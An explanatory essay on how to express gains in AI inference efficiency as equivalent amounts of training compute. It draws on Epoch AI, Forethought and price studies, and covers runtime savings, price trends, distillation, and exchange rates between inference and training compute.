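# Converting inference-efficiency gains into training-compute equivalents

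## Training compute, inference compute and the question of a common unit

A company can get better results from an AI language model by using more computation to train it or by letting the finished model do more computation each time someone uses it. Suppose the company finds a way, without any further training, to run its model with a tenth of the computation and no loss in answer quality. People who estimate how fast AI is improving mostly count in units of training, and it isn't obvious how much extra training this discovery is worth.

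Savings of about this size do happen. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed its V3.2 model with a family called V4. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (Hugging Face hosts openly published models), V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's arithmetic per token when working on a text of a million tokens, and V4-Pro needs 27%. A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which language models read and write. Neither figure quite fits the imagined case, which requires a tenth of the arithmetic for the same quality of answer. V4-Pro needs more than a tenth, and V4-Flash is a different, smaller model whose 10% figure doesn't show that its answers are as good as V3.2's.

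### Paying once and paying every time

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses, once, to produce a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The later stages are called post-training. In recent models, much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to a good score. A figure for training compute may cover pre-training alone or both pre-training and RL, so it is worth checking which stages a given estimate includes.

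Inference compute is the compute a model uses after training, each time it does a task. Some writers call it test-time compute or runtime compute. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The model has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and writing each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 therefore took about as much compute as writing a trillion tokens. A service that wrote a thousand tokens a day for each of 100 million users would write that many in ten days.

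A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later use, while each new use adds its own inference cost. The research organisation Epoch AI accepts this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* but points out that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so the burden of inference costs may not last.

Quantities like these vary so widely that people in the field compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, 1.5 OOM is a factor of about 32, and 2 OOM is a factor of 100. Successive savings can then be added instead of multiplied, so a tenfold saving followed by a hundredfold saving is 1 OOM plus 2 OOM, or 3 OOM. The company in the example has saved 1 OOM of inference compute.

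### The line that shifts left

Algorithmic progress, or software progress, is the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, due to better algorithms or data. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues call one algorithm twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. Researchers hold performance fixed and measure compute because a factor of compute, unlike a gain of a few points on a test, means the same thing from one year to the next.

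Anson Ho's guide for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), explains the method with a plot of capability against training compute, with compute marked in orders of magnitude (OOMs). For a fixed training recipe, capability rises with compute along a line. An improved recipe, for example one that filters the training data, reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its line sits to the left of the first. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the efficiency gain.

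Suppose, for illustration, that the old recipe needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score and the new one needs 10²⁴. The line has moved 1 OOM to the left, a tenfold gain. If the developer now spends the full 10²⁵ FLOP on the new recipe, the model reaches a higher score that would have required 10²⁶ FLOP with the old recipe. The model's effective compute is therefore 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference date. Epoch AI estimates that real training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. If software efficiency also tripled each year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year.

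Ho and colleagues turned the picture into an equation that they could fit to data. They began with an established scaling law for the loss L, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token (lower is better). For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. The second and third terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. Next they assumed that, as research advances, each parameter and each token of data does the work of more than one:

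N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year, Y₀ the reference year, and α′ and β′ the rates of progress. Training compute is about 6ND. Effective compute is then 6 · N_eff · D_eff, which works out as real compute times exp((α′ + β′)(Y − Y₀)). With a dataset of more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a fixed performance had halved about every eight months.

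Training estimates from this equation include only some inference savings. If the company's discovery is better software for serving the model, N, D and L do not change, so the estimate does not either. If it is a new recipe that reaches the same loss with fewer parameters, the estimate includes part of the saving, because the smaller model takes less compute to train as well as to run.

The picture also has weak points, which carry over to anything else expressed in the same unit. Ho warns that the two lines need not be parallel. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at a range of small training scales. As Ho reads the results, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. An efficiency gain therefore applies to a particular scale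 of training, and the claim that it is "worth ten times the training compute" is incomplete without that scale. The largest runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, though, so extending the trend to the 10²³ FLOP of a modern model is a long extrapolation.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger or longer-thinking one, causes a different problem. It is a common way to get a model that needs little compute to run. The small model reaches its score with very little training compute of its own, which looks like a big shift to the left. Ho points out that the shift does not let a developer go beyond what the larger model could already do, so multiplying the budget by it gives an effective compute that nobody could use to reach a new level of capability.

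One established way to express a non-training improvement in training units is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for an unimproved model to match the improved one. If a technique raises a benchmark score as much as using five times the pre-training compute would, its CEG is 5. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Epoch AI and several collaborators, uses the CEG to measure techniques that developers add to a model after pre-training, such as giving it tools or having it produce several answers and pick the best. Most of the techniques surveyed had a CEG between 5 and 30, and most did not change the compute needed to run the model. Some raised it by up to about 100 times, and in those cases part of the gain comes from the extra inference compute, which the CEG doesn't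 count.

### What the count leaves out

Early in the guide, Ho names inference as another kind of software progress but sets it aside. A footnote adds that improvements in inference efficiency, which allow more copies of an AI system to run, are separate from the training figures. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes that estimates exist for training but systematic work on inference has been scarce, even though inference efficiency determines how many "virtual workers" can run in parallel.

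Cheaper inference is nevertheless a large part of what AI research delivers. In *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), OpenAI reports that its model Terra matches the earlier GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price, and credits optimisations at every major layer of its systems. In *Building abundant intelligence*, OpenAI also says that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped optimise the software that serves its models to users. Hess (2026) reported a further saving the same summer in *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*.

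*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question when scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. Not all of this 725-fold drop comes from research, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper and when a company can no longer charge a premium for being first. Roodman and Bye suggest that losing this premium is one reason prices drop fastest just after a new level of performance appears. Even so, the drop is large enough that it could include a lot of software progress that a training-only measure would mostly miss.

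The term "algorithmic progress" is used for both training and inference, which makes the difference between them easy to overlook. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, opens with three well-known figures for algorithmic progress, which imply halving times of about 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is Epoch AI's figure for training compute. The last concerns inference and comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues. They took the falling price of running openly published models, divided out the falling price of hardware, and treated the remainder as a reduction in the operations needed for a given problem. These two figures are similar but measure different quantities, and their similarity does not show whether a forecaster should use one, add the two, or treat one as a check on the other.

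### Longer thinking as the bridge

Reasoning models are the proposed link between the two counts. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by RL, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Letting it write more uses more inference compute and, on many tasks, raises its score. More training raises the score too. If longer thinking can replace training, then a gain in inference efficiency is equivalent to some amount of training. The company with the tenfold saving can let its model think ten times as long with the same inference compute, measure the improvement, and ask how much extra training would have produced it.

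The argument requires an exchange rate, meaning the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of inference compute that replace one OOM of training compute at equal performance. Drawing on earlier work in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the research organisation Forethought roughly estimates that 1 OOM more inference compute often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM more pre-training, which implies an exchange rate of between 1 and 2. A high rate is bad for the company because a large increase in inference compute then replaces only a little training compute.

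Developers already trade in the other direction, using extra training compute to reduce inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes overtraining, in which a developer trains a smaller model on more data than would minimise training compute. The extra training happens once, and every later use takes less compute because the compute needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the size of the model. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives an example in which a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and another 10²⁶ to run. With a further 10²⁶ FLOP, its owner can double the output either by running twice as many copies or by training a more efficient model that needs no more inference compute than the original. The trade works only within a limited range, often a few OOMs, beyond which each further OOM on one side saves less and less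 on the other.

The training equivalent of an inference saving describes what the saving could achieve, whatever the company actually does with it. If the company cuts its prices or serves more customers instead, no model gets smarter. There is some evidence that savings do go into longer reasoning. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built price indices from 21,024 posted prices and found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased their use of tokens faster than the price of a token fell. However, price data can't show how much training those extra tokens replaced.

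Forecasts of self-accelerating AI research depend on how much each round of research improves the AI systems that will carry out the next one. Inference efficiency matters because it allows the same chips to run more AI researchers or give each of them longer to think. Forecasters may understate this feedback if they ignore inference savings, and could easily overstate it if they convert the savings into training-compute equivalents at the wrong rate.

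Converting the tenfold saving into a training-compute equivalent starts with measuring it at fixed quality, so that a drop in quality isn't counted as an efficiency gain. The equivalent is the saving, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), divided by the exchange rate. That rate has to be chosen from measurements in settings as different as the board game Hex and reasoning models on science exams. Adding the result to an estimate of algorithmic progress then requires leaving out savings that the training figures already include. Whether the result also belongs in the returns parameter, which determines whether fully automated research would speed itself up, is a separate and harder question.

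## Measuring a runtime saving at fixed quality

The runtime saving, S, is the factor by which the computing needed to produce the same output falls. If a task used 50 cents of computing and now uses 5 cents, and the answers are just as good, S is 10. Computing can be measured in arithmetic operations, tokens or dollars, and these can give very different values of S for the same improvement. Quality is nearly always judged by benchmark score, and systems with equal scores may not give equally good answers.

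### Where the savings come from

The cost of a task is the cost per token times the number of tokens the model writes. Researchers can lower the cost per token by reducing the arithmetic each token requires or by wasting less of the chip's time. They can also get the model to write fewer tokens.

Smaller models need less arithmetic, and so do pruned models, from which developers have deleted the least important parameters. Sparse attention reduces arithmetic without changing the model's size. In ordinary attention, a model compares the current token with every earlier token to find the relevant ones. For the last token of a million-token text, that takes about a million comparisons in each layer. With sparse attention, a quick first pass selects perhaps two thousand earlier tokens, and the model makes the full comparison only with those, which cuts the number of full comparisons 500-fold.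 The total saving is much smaller, because the first pass also takes computation and the rest of the model works as before. The saving also depends on the task, since a thousand-token text is too short for the first pass to exclude any tokens.

Quantization, or storing each parameter in fewer bits, usually appears on the same list. It doesn't change the number of operations, but each operation uses fewer hardware resources, and going from 8 bits to 4 halves the parameter data the chip fetches from memory.

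Reading a model's parameters from memory can take much longer than the arithmetic done with them. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning the ones used to write a given token, each stored in one byte. Writing a token takes about 200 billion operations, but the chip must also read 100 gigabytes from memory. Suppose, in round numbers, that the chip can do 10¹⁵ operations and read 3 terabytes each second. The arithmetic then takes 0.2 milliseconds and the reading takes 33 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* defines arithmetic intensity as the amount of math a computation does per byte it moves, which determines whether the chip or its memory is the limit.

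Batching uses the idle time. The parameters are the same for every user, so the chip can read them once and apply them to a hundred users' requests together. The arithmetic then takes 20 milliseconds, still less than the 33 milliseconds spent reading, so the chip produces a hundred tokens in the time it needed for one. Cost per token falls by a factor of nearly 100, while operations per token do not change.

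Real systems gain less than this because each request needs its own key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the earlier tokens of that conversation. Caches take up memory and limit how many requests fit in a batch, so compressing them lets the same chip serve more users. Larger batches also make each user wait longer. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, says a buyer can pick two of "fast, big, or cheap". A fair measurement of S therefore has to hold speed fixed as well as quality.

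Speculative decoding saves time by doing extra arithmetic. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, for example four, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The pass takes little longer than writing one token would, because the chip still reads the large model's parameters only once. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token. If it accepts two guesses on average, each pass produces three tokens for about five tokens' worth of the large model's arithmetic. Arithmetic per token rises by about two thirds, while time per token falls by nearly a factor of three. With the usual acceptance rule, the text has the same statistical distribution as text from the large model alone, so quality is fixed.

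Runtime savings from different techniques don't always multiply. A server that already runs large batches has little spare arithmetic capacity for speculative decoding to use, so measuring each technique separately and multiplying the results will overstate the combined saving S.

The remaining way to save runtime compute is to generate fewer tokens. A developer can reward a reasoning model for correct answers and penalize it for length, or train it on shortened versions of its own successful reasoning. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less verbose between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. A model that does more of its thinking within each token also needs fewer tokens, but it may have to be larger, and a larger model uses more compute per token.

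### Counting tokens and counting dollars

Token counts and costs can give very different values of S. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini on high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on low effort needed about 5 million. That is 8.6 times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold, according to Epoch AI, so each output token of the newer model cost nearly three times as much. S would therefore be 8.6 if measured in tokens and about 3 if measured in cost.

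An operation count would help to settle such a case, but companies rarely publish the size of their models. Even when they do, the count leaves out the savings from batching, cache compression and quantization, and it rises with speculative decoding even though runtime falls. Price reflects all of these savings, because a provider that serves more users per chip can charge each of them less, whichever technique it uses.

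A fall in price can also reflect better chips, which are not software progress. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales and finds that the world's capacity for agentic work, in which a model takes many steps with tools, grew 4.6-fold while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Hardware improvements therefore let each unit of arithmetic support about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier. An analyst who corrects prices only for cheaper arithmetic would wrongly credit that 1.8-fold gain to software.

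Prices can also fall because margins shrink. OpenAI announced its small model GPT-5.6 Luna on June 26, 2026 and cut the price by 80% on July 30. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that without the cut Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Taken at face value, the cut is a saving of S = 5 in five weeks on a model with the same name. Some of it may reflect better serving software, but outsiders can't tell how much. The 725-fold fall from o3 to Luna that Roodman and Bye estimated probably includes the cut. Their interval of just under 18 months, from the end of January 2025 to the end of July 2026, fits the date of the cut better than the launch date. At Luna's launch price, the fall would have been about 145-fold.

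Some prices may even be below cost. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the price decline could be a subsidy to users.

### How fast prices fall at a fixed score

The largest published numbers come from Epoch AI's 2025 comparison of six benchmarks. It tracked the price per million tokens of the cheapest model that reached each of several performance milestones, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. That price fell 40-fold a year for the GPT-4 milestone, and between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across all the milestones. The fastest falls came in the most recent year, and Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

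By February 2026 Epoch AI had backed away from using these figures as evidence of what a capability costs. They don't account for reasoning models, which may be cheap per token but write many more tokens, and they are probably unusually vulnerable to contamination (test questions leaking into training data). Epoch's rough estimate of the trend was now 5- to 10-fold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues dealt with the token problem in *The Price of Progress* by pricing the whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used, from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price any provider was charging, which they recovered from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted

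log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ · (score) + β₂ · (time)

with the score on a logit scale, ln(Y/(1 − Y)), because scores can't exceed 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the rate at which the price changes when the score doesn't. Their main sample was the price-performance frontier, which leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

Their estimate of algorithmic progress uses only openly published, or open-weight, models, because anyone can serve these and competition keeps the price close to cost. Before and after dividing out cheaper hardware, the results for GPQA Diamond and for AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, were these:

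| Benchmark and sample | Yearly fall in price | After removing hardware | 90% interval after removing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, frontier, all models | 5.3× | 3.7× | 1.7–8.1× |
| GPQA Diamond, frontier, open-weight | 4.6× | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| GPQA Diamond, every open-weight model | 1.2× | 0.85× | 0.4–1.7× |
| AIME, frontier, all models | 11.7× | 8.2× | 3.7–18.1× |
| AIME, frontier, open-weight | 4.7× | 3.3× | 1.4–7.9× |
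| AIME, every open-weight model | 2.7× | 1.9× | 1.0–3.6× |

The widely quoted figure of about 3× a year is for the open-weight frontier, where the two benchmarks agree closely. When all open-weight models are included, the GPQA figure is below 1, which means no measurable progress. Gundlach and colleagues think that developers away from the frontier are optimising for other things, such as speed or skills the benchmark doesn't test. That may well be right, but 3× is still a rate for the best available practice, not for the typical model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they had 13 frontier data points and an interval wide enough to include no progress.

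The rate also depends heavily on the score. Across all models, the price of results in the top band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, against 1.7-fold in the lowest band. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall 13-fold a year overall on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, without removing the effects of hardware and margins. They find a similar pattern over time, with the price of a newly reached score falling at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

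*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, uses data from Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently. It reports that the cost per task at one fixed level of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index fell from $1.22 in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. The index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, with about a third of the weight on multi-step agentic work, so it is harder to game than a single exam. But the period is short and includes the Luna price cut, and the calculation does not remove the effects of hardware or profit margins.

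At the other extreme, Zhu found in the September 2026 version of the paper that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, about a factor of 2. That index covers the whole market, not just the cheapest way to reach each score, and the gap between it and 13× resembles the gap between every model and the frontier in the table. When Zhu removed benchmarks suspected of contamination, the ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points. An estimate of S at "fixed quality" depends on the measured distance between models, which can shift even when their order stays the same.

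### From a price to S

In the FrontierMath comparison, the price fell about 3-fold in eight months. Chips deliver roughly 1.3 times as much arithmetic per dollar each year, or 1.3^(8/12) ≈ 1.19 times as much over eight months. Dividing 3 by 1.19 leaves a price fall of about 2.5-fold after adjusting for hardware.

Both models are proprietary, so the estimate also needs correcting for changes in margins. In the table, the frontier price fell faster for all models than for open-weight ones, by a factor of 1.15 a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this difference to shrinking margins. Over eight months, the factors come to 1.10 and 1.84. Dividing the estimate by each factor gives an S of about 2.3 or 1.4, so the saving is somewhere between 0.14 and 0.36 OOM. The token count gave an S of 8.6, or 0.93 OOM, for the same pair of models.

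Each correction applies an average to a single case, which is unreliable. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, a benchmark of chips and serving software, describe hardware as improving in yearly jumps and software continuously, so an eight-month window could contain a whole hardware jump or none. If chips also gained in memory and networking during 2025 at the pace Li measured later, the lower estimate of S would vanish.

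Even the figure for chips is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which would mean dividing by 1.3. They describe it as costs dropping by 30% a year and divide by 1.43. With 1.3, their GPQA result would be 3.5× instead of 3.2×. The difference is small relative to the interval of 1.5 to 6.8, but the inconsistency has carried over into later work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives hardware progress as about 1.3× a year alongside the 3.22× figure, which receives half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress.

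*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier analysis by the same team, avoided the hardware correction by comparing old and new models at prices from a single period in 2025. Providers run every model on current chips, so price differences mostly reflect the models and not the year's hardware. The cheapest open-weight models at a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, became about 12 times cheaper a year, but a regression on all models within a range of scores gave only 3 to 4 times a year. The analysis priced a fixed mix of three input tokens to one output token, so it didn't include the cost of the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. Input prices were also falling almost twice as fast as output prices, and long reasoning is nearly all output.

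Energy measurements provide a check that doesn't involve prices. Gundlach and colleagues cite a measurement by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that energy efficiency, with hardware held constant, improved 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025, and they present it as similar to their own estimate of 3× a year. But 3.1-fold over two years is about 1.8× a year, which is much closer to their estimate for the lowest score band than to their headline figure.

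### Distillation and the larger model behind it

Steven Byrnes accepts the figure of about 3× a year and argues, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that distillation explains most of it. Better serving software can't produce a steady exponential, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a parameter can't take up less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that such work might give a 20-fold gain over a sloppy first version and perhaps 3-fold many months later, after which little remains. Improvements to the models' core design are also modest. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, gave a one-time gain of 2- or 3-fold. Distillation can keep producing gains because the largest models keep improving, and small models trained on their outputs improve with them, passing scores that used to require a big model.

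Byrnes, who acknowledges having no experience training language models, does not measure distillation's share, but some of the evidence fits his explanation. Prices fall fastest at high scores, where a strong model to copy would help most, and Gundlach and colleagues name distillation and mixture-of-experts as possible reasons. Their earlier analysis also found that the cost per active parameter had fallen relatively little among high-quality models, which suggests that most of the saving there came from needing fewer parameters.

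The ceiling on serving software gives only limited support to the claim that distillation caused most of the measured price fall. It rules out gains of 3× a year indefinitely, but the price data cover only 19 months, over which 3.2× a year compounds to about sixfold. Byrnes's own guesses imply that serving software could account for a good part of that. Better training data can also reduce the number of active parameters, as can overtraining, which doesn't require a larger model to copy. Distillation is probably a large part of the fall, and it is a plausible guess that it accounts for most of it.

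The share of a saving that comes from distillation matters because a distilled model depends on another training run, either by the same developer or by someone else. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and then 10²⁴ to train a small one on its outputs. The small model matches an older system's score at a tenth of the inference cost, so S = 10 at that score. Without the large model, the same 10²⁴ FLOP would have produced a weaker small model, and some or all of the tenfold saving would not exist. By contrast, a saving from a better way of batching requests does not depend on any larger model.

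The dependence also limits where the saving applies, because a distilled model doesn't go beyond what the larger one could already do. If the biggest training runs stopped growing, the small models would approach the capabilities of the big ones and this source of savings would run out. In any case, Epoch AI expects there to be a minimum number of parameters below which no amount of distillation produces strong general agents. It also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. An S measured on a benchmark may therefore be too high for the work people want done. Part of the remaining saving is a return on training compute that a forecaster has probably already counted.

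## Two ways to turn a runtime saving into training compute

Suppose a developer has reliably measured an S of 10. The developer can use the saving in two ways. The finished model can think longer about each task with the same compute as before, and an exchange rate converts the longer thinking into training compute. Or the developer can apply the saving to the next training run, which reduces training compute directly, with no exchange rate, because modern training includes a lot of inference. The two calculations usually give different answers.

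### Through an exchange rate

AI systems can be plotted on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both in orders of magnitude (OOMs). The systems that reach a given score form an equal-performance curve. The curve slopes downward because a model with less training compute needs more inference compute to reach the same score. The exchange rate x is the steepness of the curve, or how many OOMs of added inference compute make up for removing one OOM of training compute.

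Now take a model with training compute T that uses inference compute I on each task. A saving of S lets it do S times as much thinking for the old cost, which has the same effect as raising I to S × I. On the chart the model moves up by log₁₀ S, to a higher equal-performance curve. To find out how much training would have done the same job, follow that higher curve down and to the right until inference compute is back at I. The way down is log₁₀ S OOMs long, and each OOM of inference given up costs 1/x OOM of training. The journey ends at a training compute of

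T × 10^((log₁₀ S)/x) = T × S^(1/x)

The training-compute equivalent of the saving is a factor of S^(1/x), because an unimproved model with that much more training compute would score as well as the improved model given S times the thinking time. For S = 10 and x = 1, the factor is 10. For S = 10 and x = 1.5, the saving of 1 OOM is equivalent to 1/1.5 = 0.67 OOM of training compute, a factor of about 4.6.

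When x is above 1, the formula shrinks errors in S. The comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath gave an S of 1.4, 2.3 or 8.6, depending on the corrections and on whether one counts dollars or tokens. At x = 1.5, the training equivalents are 1.25, 1.7 and 4.2, so the highest is a little over three times the lowest, compared with about six times for S.

The philosopher Toby Ord expressed the same idea as a rule of thumb in the essay Forethought published in 2025. Effective OOMs equal the OOMs of pre-training plus 0.7 times the OOMs of inference, which corresponds to an x of about 1.4. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like a 10²⁷ FLOP model once it has 10,000 times the inference compute. The rule gives a gain of 2.8 OOMs, slightly less than the 3 in the example. Ord also cautioned against relying on such formulas, partly because extra thinking helps much more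 on some tasks than on others.

Epoch AI reached the same exponent from a different starting point, in its argument that AI has increasing returns to scale. It assumes that doubling inference compute (I) doubles output, because twice as many copies of a model do twice the work, and that one OOM of training compute (T) always trades for c OOMs of inference, where c is its name for x. Output must then be proportional to I × T^c, so a saving of S raises output as much as multiplying T by S^(1/c) would. But output here means the total work done by all the copies, and the extra inference may go into running more copies instead of longer thinking. Ten copies of a model that can't solve a problem may well leave it unsolved, so Epoch AI is assuming that the two uses of a saving have the same value.

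### What has to be true for the formula to hold

The saving converts to training compute only if it goes into longer thinking, not into lower prices or more users. If a developer doubles the number of users and lets the model think five times as long, only the factor of 5 counts, and that factor is worth 5^(1/1.5) ≈ 2.9 times the training compute at x = 1.5.

The saving also has to hold for the longer answers. Longer chains of thought need larger key-value caches, so an S measured on short answers may be too high for answers ten times as long. With sparse attention, that S would be too low, because sparse attention saves more as the text grows.

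The curve also has to be straight on the logarithmic chart, at least over the range the saving covers. Suppose x is 1 for the first OOM of extra thinking and 2 for the next. A hundredfold saving is then equivalent to 10 × 10^(1/2), or about 32, times the training compute. Measuring x near the starting point and extending the line would give 100 instead.

Extra inference can substitute for training compute only up to a point. Ord noted that techniques for using more inference often plateau, after which more compute doesn't help. If a model's score stops rising once it thinks five times as long, a tenfold saving is equivalent to only 5^(1/x) times as much training compute, and the remaining twofold saving can go only into lower prices or more users.

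The answer also depends on the type of training compute. Most estimates of x compare inference with pre-training. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reads OpenAI's published charts as showing that ten times the RL compute helps about as much as three times the inference compute. If so, a tenfold inference saving is worth about 100 times the RL compute, but perhaps five to ten times the pre-training compute. The RL figure is larger only because each tenfold increase in RL compute improved performance less than pre-training did.

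The exchange rate also depends on whether inference is counted in tokens or compute. When developers follow the recipe that minimises training compute, they split a tenfold increase in training compute evenly between parameters and data, so the model has about 3.2 times as many parameters and uses about 3.2 times as much compute per token. Suppose a small model has to write 1.5 OOMs more tokens to match a model with ten times its training compute. Each of its tokens takes half an OOM less compute, so it uses only 1 OOM more compute in total. The exchange rate is therefore 1.5 in tokens and 1 in compute, which makes a tenfold runtime saving equivalent to 4.6× the training compute if inference is counted in tokens and 10× if it is counted in compute. Both figures are correct, but they hold different things fixed. A model with 4.6 times the training compute matches the original model with the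 saving while writing as many tokens as the original did without it, so it uses more inference compute. A model with 10 times the training compute matches it using the same inference compute. The definition of x used here requires counting in compute, but many published charts have tokens on the axis.

### The cheapest mix of training and inference

A company cares about its total bill as well as the cost of each task. Ege Erdil worked out what the exchange rate implies for that total in the 2024 Epoch AI analysis that also described overtraining. He started from the observation that annual inference and training compute seemed to be about the same size, for no obvious reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers trained models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token took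 about three times as much compute as generating one.

Erdil explains that a company that spends far more on inference than on training, or the reverse, can save money by shifting some spending from the larger to the smaller. Suppose it uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) for training and 100 for inference, and that each OOM of extra training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same quality by one OOM. If it trains with ten times as much compute, it uses 10 zettaFLOP for each, so its total falls from 101 to 20.

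The general result covers any exchange rate. Let β OOMs of training trade for α OOMs of inference, so that x = α/β. Suppose the pair (T, I) is already the cheapest way to reach some level of performance. Every other pair on the same equal-performance curve has the form (10^(−βt) T, 10^(αt) I) for some number t, and its total compute is

C(t) = 10^(−βt) T + 10^(αt) I

Since (T, I) is the cheapest pair, C has its minimum at t = 0 and its slope there is zero. Differentiating and setting t = 0 gives

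ln(10) × (αI − βT) = 0, so αI = βT

The mix that minimizes C therefore gives training the share T/(T + I) = α/(α + β) and inference the share β/(α + β). C curves upward everywhere, so this is the only minimum. In terms of x, training gets x/(1 + x) of the compute, which is half at x = 1, 60% at x = 1.5 and two thirds at x = 2.

Erdil checks the result with 300 zettaFLOP and x = 2. If the company splits this compute evenly between training and inference, it can increase training compute by 0.1 OOM, cut inference compute by 0.2 OOM, and get the same performance with about 283 zettaFLOP, which is nearly the minimum for that performance. If it starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to about 315.

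Erdil notes in a footnote that the proof needs the trade between training and inference compute to hold only near the mix the company actually uses, not over many orders of magnitude. Likewise, x in S^(1/x) should be the slope at the model's current position, and a slope measured on a system with a very different balance of training and inference may not apply.

In Erdil's picture, a training-compute equivalent can also mislead someone thinking about budgets. Suppose the company at 10 + 10 zettaFLOP with x = 1 spends a tenfold saving on longer thinking. To match that gain with training alone, it would need 100 zettaFLOP of training and 10 of inference, or 110 in total. It could match the gain with less compute by raising both to about 31.6, for a total of 63. So the saving is worth 10 times the training compute but about 3.2 times the whole compute budget. The general factor for the whole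 budget is S^(1/(1+x)), which is 2.5 for a tenfold saving at x = 1.5. A forecaster should use this smaller factor when comparing software gains with growth in a company's total compute, and the larger one when comparing them with growth in training compute at fixed inference compute per task.

The way companies divide their compute is weak evidence about the value of x. Erdil's model assumes that developers know future demand in advance, and they don't. Compute used later is also cheaper than compute used up front, which favours inference, while limits on memory bandwidth may constrain inference more than training.

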